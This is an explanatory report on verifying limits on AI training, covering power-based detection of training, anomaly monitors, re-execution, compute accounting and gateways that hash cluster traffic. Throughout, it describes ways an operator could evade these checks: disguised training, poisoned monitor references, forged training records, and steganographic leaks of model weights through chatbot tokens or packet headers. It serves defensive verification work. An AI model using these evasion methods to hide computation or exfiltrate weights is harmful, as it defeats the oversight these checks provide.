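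The disguises slowed the operator's training by 28 to 69 percent, depending on the model and the disguise. To test the classifier on an unfamiliar disguise, Gargiulo and Kulp trained it on three of them and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under every disguise except diluted LoRA, for which it detected only 48 to 88 percent.

Diluted LoRA is hard to detect because the optimizer update takes up only about 1 percent of a five-second recording and hardly affects statistics for the whole recording. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a second test that looks for the update itself. It averages the current over every 20 milliseconds, takes the lowest of these averages, and calculates

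depth of dip = 1 − lowest average / median current.

A pause in the GPU's work also causes a dip, but the remaining current then fluctuates mostly at high frequencies. The test therefore counts a deep dip as training only if more than half of the signal's power during the dip lies below 10 kilohertz. With this addition, detection of diluted LoRA rose to between 98 and 100 percent.

Gargiulo and Kulp designed the second test with this disguise in mind, and a different disguise might get past it. They set its threshold so that it caused no false alarms on their own recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had held back. Their inference recordings also cover only models reading text, whereas a chatbot like "chat-serve-eu" would spend much of its time generating answers.

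### Training as a rhythm in a building's power

An inspector may not be able to put a probe on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* studies a meter at the rack or the building's power supply, which would be easier to install and guard but might take only about ten readings a second. That is too slow to show the details of a single optimizer update. But when many GPUs train a model together, they all calculate at the same time and then exchange weight updates, which takes less power, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

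Training doesn't keep a perfectly regular rhythm because every step has to wait for the slowest GPU, so one overheating chip can change the pace for hours. In simulations, a test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 percent of training runs with a steady pace, but only 23 percent of those whose pace typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

The paper solves this with a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. A program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then looks for a path through the frames that follows a strong frequency as it drifts. If the path uses frequency *k*ⱼ in frame *j*, its score is

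*V* = (1/*N*) [Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|].

Here *N* is the number of frames, and *L* measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the frequency stands out from the others in its frame. The second sum penalizes jumps from one frequency to another. Training has a rhythm that drifts slowly, so it produces a path with a high score. Inference causes large fluctuations too, but no single path follows them for long. The program reports training if the best path scores above a threshold.

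This method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training with the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The method also detected every run when training made up as little as a fifth of the load. For comparison, job 48213 would use about a quarter of the example cluster's GPUs.

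Only one of eight disguises hid a large share of the training. It requires the operator to vary the amount of work per training step enormously, which makes the rhythm less regular. The most effective version escaped detection in 73 percent of five-minute windows, but over a whole day the method caught 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. Uneven steps also make training less efficient. In an experiment with a small model of 30 million parameters, training took 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. It is unclear whether large models would need as much extra computation.

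All the power readings came from a simulation, because data center operators don't share measurements of whole facilities. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but nobody has checked the simulated inference against real data. The simulation also leaves out energy storage. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm in the power draw without slowing the training, so the inspector would need a meter on the chips' side of the battery or on the battery itself.

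Finding a rhythm does not prove a violation either, because permitted training or other repetitive work can cause one. The example cluster's log lists 36,000 GPU-hours of training, so the inspector should expect to find a rhythm at some point. A rhythm would contradict the log only if it appeared while the log listed nothing but inference. When permitted training is running, the inspector can't use this method to determine which job a rhythm comes from or how large that job is.

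### Did the chips run only the declared work?

A classifier has to learn to recognize training, including as many disguised forms of it as the inspector can think of. The inspector could instead record the declared work and flag anything that looks different. Scher and Thiergart proposed this approach, and Kimpson (2026) tested it in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. He built an isolation forest, a standard tool for finding outliers, using only recordings of this work. It repeatedly splits the data at random points and counts how many splits it takes to separate one five-second window from all the others. The fewer splits a window takes, the more unusual it is.

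The inspector also needs a threshold for "unusual". Kimpson set it so that 5 percent of the windows in a separate set of recordings of declared work lay above it. The two sets of recordings together form the reference. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

Although the reference contained no training, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows in which the GPU was training. This includes windows in which the training was disguised in one of five ways, such as by running it alongside inference on the same GPU. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes between stretches of declared inference. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

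The false-alarm figure offers limited reassurance because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came during that time. No alarm occurred in the less than half an hour it spent generating answers, but Kimpson calculates that such a short test is compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. Even at one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, the inspector of a 1,000-GPU cluster would have more than 100 an hour to investigate.

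An alarm means that the GPU did something missing from the reference, but not necessarily training. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which triggers an investigation but does not establish a violation. An alarm may still be enough for checking a log. If the log lists job 48213 as a chatbot but the current during that job looks nothing like the chatbot reference, the entry is doubtful whatever the GPUs were doing.

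Kimpson also tried two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings. The one trained only on ordinary work missed training that ran alongside inference at full speed. The one also trained on disguises detected it, but misclassified all of the declared prompt reading as training. An inspector could not have predicted either error from the classifiers' training data.

### Loud and silent failure

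The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference. Kimpson calls a failure loud if the monitor raises alarms on declared work, because the inspector then notices that something is wrong. When he left idle time and prompt reading out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of declared idle time, which made it useless.

The monitor fails silently if it misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. The inspector then has no reason to suspect a problem, because a working monitor would also raise no alarm if the operator were honest. This happened by accident in one test, where the recordings used to set the threshold included idle time but those used to train the isolation forest did not. Idle time looked so unusual that it pushed the threshold too high, and the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. Kimpson also found that a reference recording corrupted by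 the operator could cause a silent failure, so the inspector still needs a reference that can be trusted.

The inspector owns the probe, but the reference has to come from the operator's GPU while it does the operator's work. Kimpson compares this to warhead verification, where inspectors who compare warheads with a template have to be sure that the template is a real warhead. He recommends several precautions:

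- The inspector should be present for the recording and make sure that the GPU does only the declared work.
- The recording should cover several days. A short reference from a single day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.
- The inspector should regularly give the monitor known training and check that it raises an alarm. The monitor that Kimpson blinded by accident flagged only 0.17 percent of such training, so one check would have exposed it. The known training should resemble disguised training as closely as possible, because a faulty monitor may still recognize the undisguised kind.

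We don't know how well any of this would work in a data center. Kimpson tested one GPU with one small model and did not adapt his disguises to the monitor. He did not try diluted LoRA, the hardest disguise for the classifiers to detect. An operator might serve dozens of models to a changing number of users, and the reference would have to include every kind of work that results. Even on one machine, the probe missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board.

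### How much computation ran?

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter should at least limit how many operations an operator can hide. Kimpson and colleagues calculate this limit as β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the power readings cannot rule out, divided by the most the chip could do in the same period. That maximum is for the number format the operator declared, such as 16-bit numbers.

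Over the whole period, the chip uses the energy

*E* = *aD* + *bH* + *O*,

where *D* is the number of declared operations, *H* the number of hidden ones, *a* and *b* the energy per operation for each, and *O* the overhead, such as the power an idle chip draws. The inspector measures *E* and takes *D* from the declaration, but does not know *a*, *b* or *O* exactly. The energy per operation depends on the work. On Nvidia's A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the number format changed it by a factor of 13.5. The numbers themselves changed it by a factor of nearly 2, because multiplying zeros, for example, switches fewer transistors.

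The inspector has to accept any total that honest work could explain, which means any *E* up to *a*ₘₐₓ*D* + *O*ₘₐₓ. A cheating operator does the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead low and spends the energy it saves on hidden work. The most it can hide this way is

*H* = [(*a*ₘₐₓ − *a*ₘᵢₙ)*D* + (*O*ₘₐₓ − *O*ₘᵢₙ)] / *b*ₘᵢₙ.

The hidden work must also fit on the chip. If the declared work uses a share *h* of the chip's capacity, 1 − *h* remains. An A100 can process 8-bit integers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so the hidden work can be at most 2(1 − *h*) in the units of β. Both limits apply, so β is the lower of the two. More declared work can conceal more hidden work but leaves less capacity for it, so the worst case for the inspector is at an intermediate value of *h*.

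For 16-bit declared work, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Hidden 8-bit operations used as little as 0.51 picojoules each, and the overhead varied by 41.2 watts. These values give a worst case of *h* = 0.42. The operator has the other 58 percent of the capacity left and can use it at double speed, so β = 2 × 0.58 = 1.16. The power readings therefore can't rule out more hidden operations than the chip could have performed in its declared format over the entire period.

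The value of 1.16 is an upper bound because it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time, and there may be no real schedule that achieves this. To find out how much an operator could actually hide, Kimpson and colleagues compared two runs with the same declared work. The honest run used numbers that take a lot of energy to process. The cheating run used numbers that take little energy and filled the gap with hidden computation. This hidden computation took up 0.41 of the chip's capacity, yet the run's total energy stayed within the range that the inspector would have to accept. The worst case for a meter that also knows the number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

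An inspector who knows more can lower the upper bound. Each row of this table adds an assumption to the ones above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| Power readings and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work needs, from running it again under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much energy as two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
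| The chip was never cold during the period | 0.059 |

For β to drop to 0.34, inspectors must know the chip's clock speed, which affects the voltage and therefore the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method that inspectors could use today to observe the clock speed from outside. Without knowing it, running the work again leaves β at about 1. The next drop depends on assuming that the operator wants the hidden operations to compute something useful. The operations that use the least energy multiply zeros and achieve nothing, while the tested pieces of a language model needed about five times as much energy per operation. Other useful computations might need less energy than those pieces did.

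In the example cluster, GPUs with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each gave a total capacity of 2.6 × 10^24 operations for the month. If the A100 figures applied there, a β of 1.16 would leave room for 3.0 × 10^24 hidden operations, three times the draft treaty's limit. A β of 0.41 would allow 1.1 × 10^24, just over the limit, and a β of 0.059 would allow only 1.5 × 10^23. This illustration is rough because Kimpson and colleagues measured only A100s, relied on the chips' own energy counters and did not extend the bound to many chips at once.

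Every value of β also depends on the assumption that the declared work ran, which is what the inspector of a scheduler log doubts. If job 48213 never served a chatbot, the energy that the inspector attributes to the chatbot was available for training. β therefore limits what an operator can hide in addition to its declared work, but not what it can run instead of that work. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a power meter alone can't show whether the declared work ran, and they leave that check to other methods, such as re-execution.

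### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

An operator who trained a model in secret will probably want to use it elsewhere, which means moving it out of the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting a gateway device on every data link between the cluster and the outside world to hash the contents of all traffic in both directions.

The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector can pick a hash and ask the operator to send the data behind it to a secure cluster. The cluster checks whether the declared work produces the output, without showing the inspector the data. If job 48213 served a chatbot, users' questions and the chatbot's answers passed through the gateway. The operator should be able to produce both, and cannot invent them afterwards because they would not match the hashes.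 But even genuine conversations would not prove that the job needed 256 GPUs.

The inspector worries that the operator will smuggle data past such a device, and the operator worries that it will leak secrets to the inspector. Both sides would have to trust a shared processor, and the paper cites a survey which concludes that no single technique can establish this trust against a highly capable adversary. In the proposed design, each side instead relies on its own processors and can check what the other side's processors send out.

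The checks use passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber into two beams and contain no software. A splitter on the line to the inspector gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can calculate the hashes independently and confirm that nothing else is going out. The operator also controls a device that releases the hashes at regular intervals so the inspector's hash processor can't send messages through their timing. The inspector uses a splitter after that device to check whether the hashes came through unchanged.

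An operator could also hide messages in network traffic. Every packet has a header with some values that the sender can choose freely, and an operator could use them as a code. The gateway overwrites these values with random numbers. If only one side supplied the random numbers, it could hide a message in them too, so both sides help generate them. Each commits to a number before learning the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random. The gateway also holds packets briefly and sends them on a fixed schedule.

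The largest remaining leak is in the chatbot's answers. Rerunning a language model on the same question can produce a different output because of small rounding differences, so the check has to tolerate some deviation. An operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in every token (a word or part of a word). For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the paper estimates that this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster of 1,000 GPUs would need about 15 months. Software that makes inference exactly reproducible could close most of this leak, and some already exists.

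The gateway would not detect a hidden training run in progress. The GPUs could train a model for ten days without sending anything out, and the hashes would show nothing unusual. The design only makes it hard to get the model out of the building. It offers less protection if the result is small, because even a very slow leak could carry a hidden model's short answer to a single question. The paper suggests adding taps to the network between the servers to check the computation itself.

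The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. Somebody would have to stop the operator's staff from carrying a hard drive out or installing a secret radio link, and the paper leaves this physical monitoring to others. So far, the gateway exists only as a specification and a software simulation. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

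## Can re-running jobs and adding up chip-hours close the gap?

The most direct way to test a declaration is to repeat some of the declared work and see whether the results match. A current probe can show that job 48213 behaved like a chatbot, but re-execution can show that a particular model produces the answer the operator has on file for a particular question.

An inspector cannot re-run a job from the scheduler log alone, because the log holds only a few lines about each job and nothing that can be run. The operator also has to keep the code, model, inputs and results. Even then, the inspector learns only about the work the operator declared. To rule out other work on the same chips, the inspector has to add up the GPU-hours the declared work needed and see how many are left.

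### Commit first, sample later

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a record-keeping procedure for training, intended to settle who owns a stolen model and to check the work of outsiders who train part of one. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints. Under the scheme, the developer keeps the checkpoints, the training program's settings, a list of the examples used in each step and hashes of those examples, and publishes a signed and encrypted version of this record.

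To check a stretch of training, the inspector loads the checkpoint *W*ₜ, runs the next *s* steps on the declared examples, and compares the resulting weights *W*′ₜ₊ₛ with the developer's next checkpoint. The stretch passes if

distance(*W*′ₜ₊ₛ, *W*ₜ₊ₛ) ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ is necessary because two runs of the same training code rarely end with exactly the same weights. Jia and colleagues check the stretches in which the weights changed most, rather than a random sample, because genuine training tends to change the weights in small steps and a forgery made with little compute is likely to contain large ones.

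Baker and colleagues extend the idea to everything a data center does. For inference, the inspector re-runs a random sample of users' questions. For a physics simulation, the inspector runs the program from one saved state and checks whether it reaches the next.

The operator has to commit to its records, by handing over their hashes, before the inspector chooses a sample. Otherwise it could make up data to fit the sample afterwards or, if it knew the sample in advance, do only that part of the work honestly. An attested log would be a good place to store the hashes.

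The re-execution has to happen in a trusted cluster to keep the code and weights confidential. This is a small data center that both sides guard and that gives the inspector only the outcome. Scher and Thiergart call such infrastructure "a tall order". Users' conversations are sensitive too, and some AI companies let customers choose not to have them stored at all. Baker and colleagues suggest storing conversations for only a few days, or letting large customers keep their own records. The inspector could also use the hashes to pick a few conversations that the operator has to keep.

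### Faithfulness and uniqueness

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) require two properties of a declared training run. The first is faithfulness, meaning that the declared work leads to the declared results, which re-execution tests. But an operator could train a model in secret and then declare a run that "started" from the finished weights. They therefore also require uniqueness, meaning that the operator can't find a different set of training data that would honestly lead to the same weights, even after a long search.

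Baker and colleagues generalize this to any kind of work. They call a declaration unique if the only practical way to produce a faithful one is to do the declared work.

Jia and colleagues had set a weaker requirement, that a forgery should take at least as much computation as the training itself. They concluded that an attacker who starts from the final weights and works backwards must do at least as much work as training forwards. But later researchers found other forgeries that take little computation, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024).

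Choi and colleagues describe two such attacks. The attacker can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the final weights, or construct training examples that push the weights toward them. To leave the attacker much less to choose, they make the starting weights and the order of the examples depend on a random seed that the developer commits to in advance.

A forger can also "glue" together the records of different training runs. Every stretch is genuine except the one where the records meet, so a random sample will probably miss it. To catch this, the inspector needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every stretch. Choi and colleagues based one on models' tendency to briefly memorize the examples they have just trained on. In experiments with small language models, they measured how much better a model did on its training examples than on examples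 it had never trained on. On average, this advantage was largest at the first checkpoint after the model had processed the examples. A checkpoint without this advantage probably did not come from the declared data.

These methods can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computation of the original run. Repeating every run in full would be more thorough, but Choi and colleagues note that a government would then need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. They acknowledge that their checks will almost certainly miss a false declaration that changes only a few examples, and that the methods are "not provably robust".

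Baker and colleagues point out that the checks also do not suit training in which the model generates its own data along the way, because nobody can fix a random order in advance. The operator's code could also copy in finished weights while appearing to train. To detect this, Baker et al. suggest that the inspector replace the part of the code that calculates the weight changes with a version known to be correct. If the operator's code really trains the model, both versions should give the same result.

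### How many checks are enough?

Suppose that a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random. The probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the example of 3,200 checks, which would find at least one false record about 96 percent of the time if 0.1 percent of the records were false. The total number of records makes no difference, so 3,200 checks would be enough for 1,000 GPUs or 100,000.

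The 1,000-GPU cluster needs far fewer random checks. To hide a prohibited run of 280,000 GPU-hours among 684,000 GPU-hours of declared inference, the operator has to falsify 41 percent of those hours. Six random checks would find at least one false hour with probability 1 − 0.59⁶, also about 96 percent.

This only works if the inspector draws random GPU-hours rather than random jobs. If the log lists 10,000 inference jobs and the operator has falsified the five largest, six randomly drawn jobs would include a falsified one only 0.3 percent of the time. The inspector should pick a random GPU-hour and check what the job using it was doing at that time.

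The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict the sample and that missing data counts as a failed check. Above all, it assumes that a false record fails when the inspector checks it. If a false record fails only with probability *q*, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − *pq*)ᵏ.

With *q* = 0.1, the six checks find the hidden run only 22 percent of the time, and the inspector would need about 76 checks to get back to 96 percent. If the operator has a forgery that always passes, *q* is zero and no number of checks will find the run. The inspector can calculate *k* but has to estimate *q* from what is known about forgeries, and someone may have invented a new one.

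Honest records can also fail a check by accident. If one in a thousand does, 3,200 checks of an honest operator will produce about three false alarms. A looser tolerance reduces false alarms but also lets more forgeries through, so the inspector wants re-run jobs to match the originals as closely as possible.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model generates one token at a time. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model then picks one partly at random. This randomness is easy to repeat because the program derives it from a seed, a number that the operator can record and share.

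Rounding can also make a re-run's result differ from the original. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding drops each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. On a GPU, the order can depend on how many other users' questions the chip is processing at the same time. In some models, which parts of the model process a token also depends on those other questions.

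These differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which token scores highest, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times, with no random choice of tokens, and gave 80 different answers.

Operators can remove much of this variation. Baker and colleagues recommend doing the calculations in whole numbers, where the order of addition doesn't matter, and re-running whole batches of questions together. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text as usual, checks it, and goes back if the check gives a different token. According to Karvonen and colleagues, specially written code can already make inference exactly repeatable if the model, the software and the type of GPU stay the same. An inspector could then compare the original answer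 with the re-run answer directly. But real services use several types of GPU and different software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect inspectors to still need statistical tests.

### Checking a chatbot's answers

Their own test requires the operator and the inspector to use the same seed. The inspector feeds the question and the operator's answer into a reference copy of the model, which calculates the scores at every position in one pass. This is typically three to five times faster than generating a new answer token by token.

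In a common method of choosing tokens, the program calculates for each token

total = score + *T* × noise,

and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from the seed, and *T*, the temperature, determines how varied the answers are. The inspector repeats this calculation at every position and measures

*d* = total of the inspector's choice − total of the operator's choice.

If both chose the same token, *d* is zero. A small difference is probably due to rounding, while a large one suggests that the operator used another model or other settings. A single token is weak evidence, so the inspector averages *d* over many tokens and compares the average with that from runs known to be honest.

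Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly detect a model whose weights had 4 bits each instead of the declared 16. This substitution matters to an inspector because the compressed model needs less memory, so the operator could use the freed chips for something else. Some subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

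The test works less well if the inspector's hardware or software differs from the operator's. For the largest model, ordinary differences between two types of GPU hid the smallest changes. One common software package gave such different results for this model that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest examples. Inspectors and operators would have to agree in advance which differences count as honest.

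A faster option is to compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally. In a second method by Karvonen and colleagues, the operator stores compressed activations, the inspector recalculates them to check for a match, and two tokens are enough to detect the 4-bit model. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that matching activations do not prove that the model wrote the text. The operator could take any text, run the model over it once and store the correct activations. Because a model processes finished text three to five times faster than it writes, the operator could get credit for several times the GPU time it used. A shared seed makes this harder, because almost every token has to be the one the model would have chosen with that seed.

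Rinberg and colleagues use the seed test for another purpose, to stop someone from stealing a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days with the test, instead of about a day. The gateway that hashes a cluster's traffic needs this kind of test.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace re-execution and avoid these statistical judgments, but they are currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

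### Adding up the hours

Suppose every conversation the inspector samples from job 48213 passes. The chatbot was real, and the model gave the answers on file. According to the log, the job held 256 GPUs for ten days. But if 64 GPUs were enough to serve the users, the other 192 were available for 46,080 GPU-hours of other work. Just over six such jobs would free enough GPU-hours for a prohibited training run, and no sample of conversations would reveal it, because all the conversations are genuine.

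Compute accounting is meant to close this hole. The inspector establishes how much the chips were used in total and subtracts what the verified work needed. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the data center then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. The total is fairly easy to establish, because the inspector can count the chips and use electricity meters to check when they were on. It is much harder to determine how many hours the verified work needed. In the simplest version that Baker and colleagues describe, the answer is

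GPU-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization).

For job 48213, suppose the inspector has confirmed 2.2 × 10^22 operations and each GPU can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. If the GPUs ran at 40 percent utilization, the chatbot needed about 15,300 GPU-hours, a quarter of the 61,440 in the log. At 10 percent, it needed about 61,100, nearly all of them. An operator who secretly used three quarters of the chips for other work would declare the same number of operations as an honest one whose chips spent most of their time waiting for data.

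To tell these two apart, the inspector must know how efficiently the chatbot could have run. Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. If the inspector assumes a high utilization, many honest operators will be unable to account for their hours, but a low assumption gives a dishonest operator room to hide something. They suggest basing the estimate on what similar clusters have achieved. The inspector's side could also help operators become more efficient, perhaps for a fee, since the operators would save on electricity.

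They describe two other versions, which rely on the instruments outside the chips:

| Basis of the account | Total use | Use explained by declared work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Hours that the chips were on | Hours that efficient chips would need for the declared operations | Honest work is often less efficient |
| Operations | Operations estimated from power readings | Declared operations, with an allowance for repeated ones | The energy per operation varies |
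| Physical signature | Hours that the chips were on | Hours in which the readings look like the declared work | Shorter work might produce the same readings |

The second row includes an allowance because training programs often calculate an intermediate result twice instead of storing it. Kimpson and colleagues found that re-execution can also narrow the energy estimate, although the inspector needs to know the chip's clock speed.

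The inspector only has to account for enough GPU-hours that the remainder is too small for a prohibited run. Such a run needs 280,000 GPU-hours, so the inspector has to account for more than 440,000 of the month's 720,000, or 61 percent. But an operator could spread the run over a year, saving the weights in between. The cluster has 8.64 million GPU-hours in twelve such months, and the inspector would have to account for about 97 percent of them. Given how uncertain utilization is, 61 percent may be achievable, but 97 percent looks very difficult.

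### Work that seems larger than it was

An operator can also make the total match by overstating how much computation the declared work took. If the inspector credits 720,000 GPU-hours to work that took 440,000, an average overstatement of 64 percent, the account balances and the operator has 280,000 GPU-hours left for undeclared work.

Baker and colleagues describe several ways an operator could declare more computation than it performed. It could claim to have done the same work more often than it did, declare calculations that have no effect on the results, or choose work whose results it can predict with little computation. The inspector can look for near-duplicates, examine the code for unnecessary calculations, and require intermediate values to match as well as final ones. Baker and colleagues expect unnecessary calculations to be the hardest to deal with. Re-running the job may not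 expose them, because the result is the same whether or not the operator performed them.

This problem would be solved if every forgery took at least as much computation as the work it imitated, which is the property Jia and colleagues wanted. Even a completely false declaration would then use up the chips, leaving the operator nothing for a hidden run, and the inspector could rely on the sum without knowing which declarations were true. But some schemes can be forged with less computation than the real work, so the inspector needs further constraints. Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting as one of these, since it limits the computation available for making forgeries. The accounting, however, relies on declarations that have passed re-execution, so an undetected weakness in either method also weakens the other.

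### Chips that could not have joined a large run

Re-running jobs supports positive claims, such as "these chips served this chatbot", but verifying a limit on training requires a negative one, such as "these chips took no part in a large training run". Compute accounting is an attempt to establish the negative claim by adding up many positive ones, and every error in them adds to the unexplained chip-hours.

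A more direct method, which Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising, is to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry a chatbot's input and output text, but not the weight updates that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together.

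Writing tokens takes far less bandwidth than exchanging training updates. A group of chips that writes 100,000 tokens per second, at four bytes each, needs a connection of 0.4 megabytes per second. A full set of updates for a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes. Sending it once over that connection would take about four days, but chips that train together normally exchange updates about once a second.

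In practice, the limit may have to be higher. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that chat services wrap every token in about 200 bytes of formatting. If that formatting also has to cross the slow connection, the limit must be about 50 times higher, and the updates would get through in two hours. The operator could avoid this by adding the formatting outside the group.

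With such a limit in place, the inspector does not need to read any code or believe any label. Job 48213 could still run as two copies of the chatbot, each on its own 128 GPUs. Scher and Thiergart think the method would require only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would need physical access to the data center and have to make sure nobody adds another cable.

A group of chips can still train a model by itself under the limit. At the draft treaty's rate, 128 H100s perform about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP in 30 days, a third of the prohibited amount, and reach 10^24 after about three months. The negative claim therefore holds for one month but not for four. Smaller groups would take longer. A group of 16 chips would need two years, and the largest models might not run efficiently on so few.

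Training methods that need less communication would weaken the claim further. If groups could train separately for hours and combine their results only occasionally, or compress their updates to a hundredth of their size, a slow connection might be good enough. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart listed progress in such distributed training among the main difficulties of verification. The inspector would have to base the limit on the best method the operator might have, which may be unpublished.

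The limit is also designed for text. A service that produces images or video has to send far more data, and a connection fast enough for that would let more weight updates through. Even a group that can only send text could contribute to a training run elsewhere by generating training examples for another model.

Petrie and colleagues propose to establish the negative claim by measuring computation directly. Their tamper-proof devices could attest that a particular set of chips had never been used to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation. This method would not depend on connection speed, but every chip in the set would need the new hardware.

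## Which claims about workload type survive when the operator controls the inputs?

An attested log can support claims about its own contents and the scheduler's decisions. It can't support a claim about whether a job was training or inference, because the operator could have produced the same log with either. To tell which it was, the inspector needs evidence that does not depend on the operator's inputs.

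A record supports a claim only if the claim is true in every situation the operator could have arranged to produce that record. The table applies this strict test, derived earlier, to seven claims about the cluster of 1,000 GPUs. It assumes that the whole central scheduler runs in a trusted execution environment and writes the log, an assumption that favors the inspector.

| Claim | Supported by the attested log alone? | What else is needed |
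|---|---|---|
| This software wrote these entries | Yes | A list of the data center's own processors, to tie the software to this site |
| This label was recorded and has not changed since | Yes | Regular copies of the latest hash, so that the operator can't withhold entries or keep a second version |
| The scheduler gave this job these chips | Yes, but not that the job used them | Approved software on the GPU servers, or an outside instrument |
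| No scheduled job exceeded a size limit that the software enforces | Yes, for each job separately | A way to tell whether several jobs were parts of one training run |
| These chips did nothing else | No | Constant monitoring of the chips, or an account of nearly all their hours |
| This job was inference | No | Re-execution of a random sample, with an estimate of the hours it needed, or readings that the operator can't influence |
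| No large training run took place | No | A confirmed inventory, an account of most chip-hours over many months, and a search for chips elsewhere |

### Claims about the record

Only the approved software has the signing key, so it must have written every entry. That remains true when an operator lies about a job, although the lie changes what the software writes.

The entry for job 48213 contained the label "inference" when the program signed it, and the label has not changed since, but the job could have either served a chatbot or trained a model. Unless the program guards against it, the operator could also save the program's state on 3 November, let it write one version of the month's log, then restart it from the saved state and have it write another. Both versions would carry valid signatures, and the operator could hand over whichever it preferred. An inspector who receives the latest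 hash every day would notice the switch, because the rewritten log would not match the hashes already delivered.

### Claims about the scheduler's decisions

As explained earlier, the log proves that the scheduler chose the 256 GPUs for job 48213, but not that the job used them.

A size limit works similarly. Suppose the approved scheduler refuses any job larger than 256 GPUs or longer than ten days, and records every change to its configuration. The inspector can read this rule in the source code, and no input from the operator can make the program break it. The claim that no scheduled job exceeded the limit therefore passes the test. But the operator could split a prohibited training run into five jobs of the permitted size, and the scheduler would correctly treat each one as a separate job.

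Claims like this survive because the software makes them true, whereas a label only describes something the software does not control. An inspector could therefore ask for labels that affect how a job runs. For example, the approved scheduler could place every job labeled "inference" on groups of chips with only a slow connection to the outside, like the 128-chip groups that Scher and Thiergart describe. An operator could still label a training job "inference", but as long as nobody adds a faster connection, the job would run where large-scale training is very inefficient, so the false label would help the operator less.

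### Claims about the chips

The log assigns all 720,000 GPU-hours to jobs, but this proves only that the scheduler assigned nothing else, because administrators can start programs without using the scheduler.

The log cannot prove that job 48213 was inference, because the record would be the same for a chatbot, a training run or an idle reservation. Other evidence can support the claim, but the operator may have influenced that evidence too. Kimpson tested a monitor that uses a current probe, in a scenario where the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records what declared work looks like. He added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the monitor's alarm threshold. Those 90 seconds made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely, even though the probe worked correctly throughout. A routine check would not have revealed the problem, because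 the monitor still flagged over 99 percent of undisguised training.

The claim that no large training run took place can be false even if every entry in the log is true. The 36,000 GPU-hours that the operator declared as training could be the last part of a run that began in another data center. The log cannot rule this out because it covers only one cluster for one month. The inspector would need to know where the weights came from, or have similar evidence about every other place where the training could have happened.

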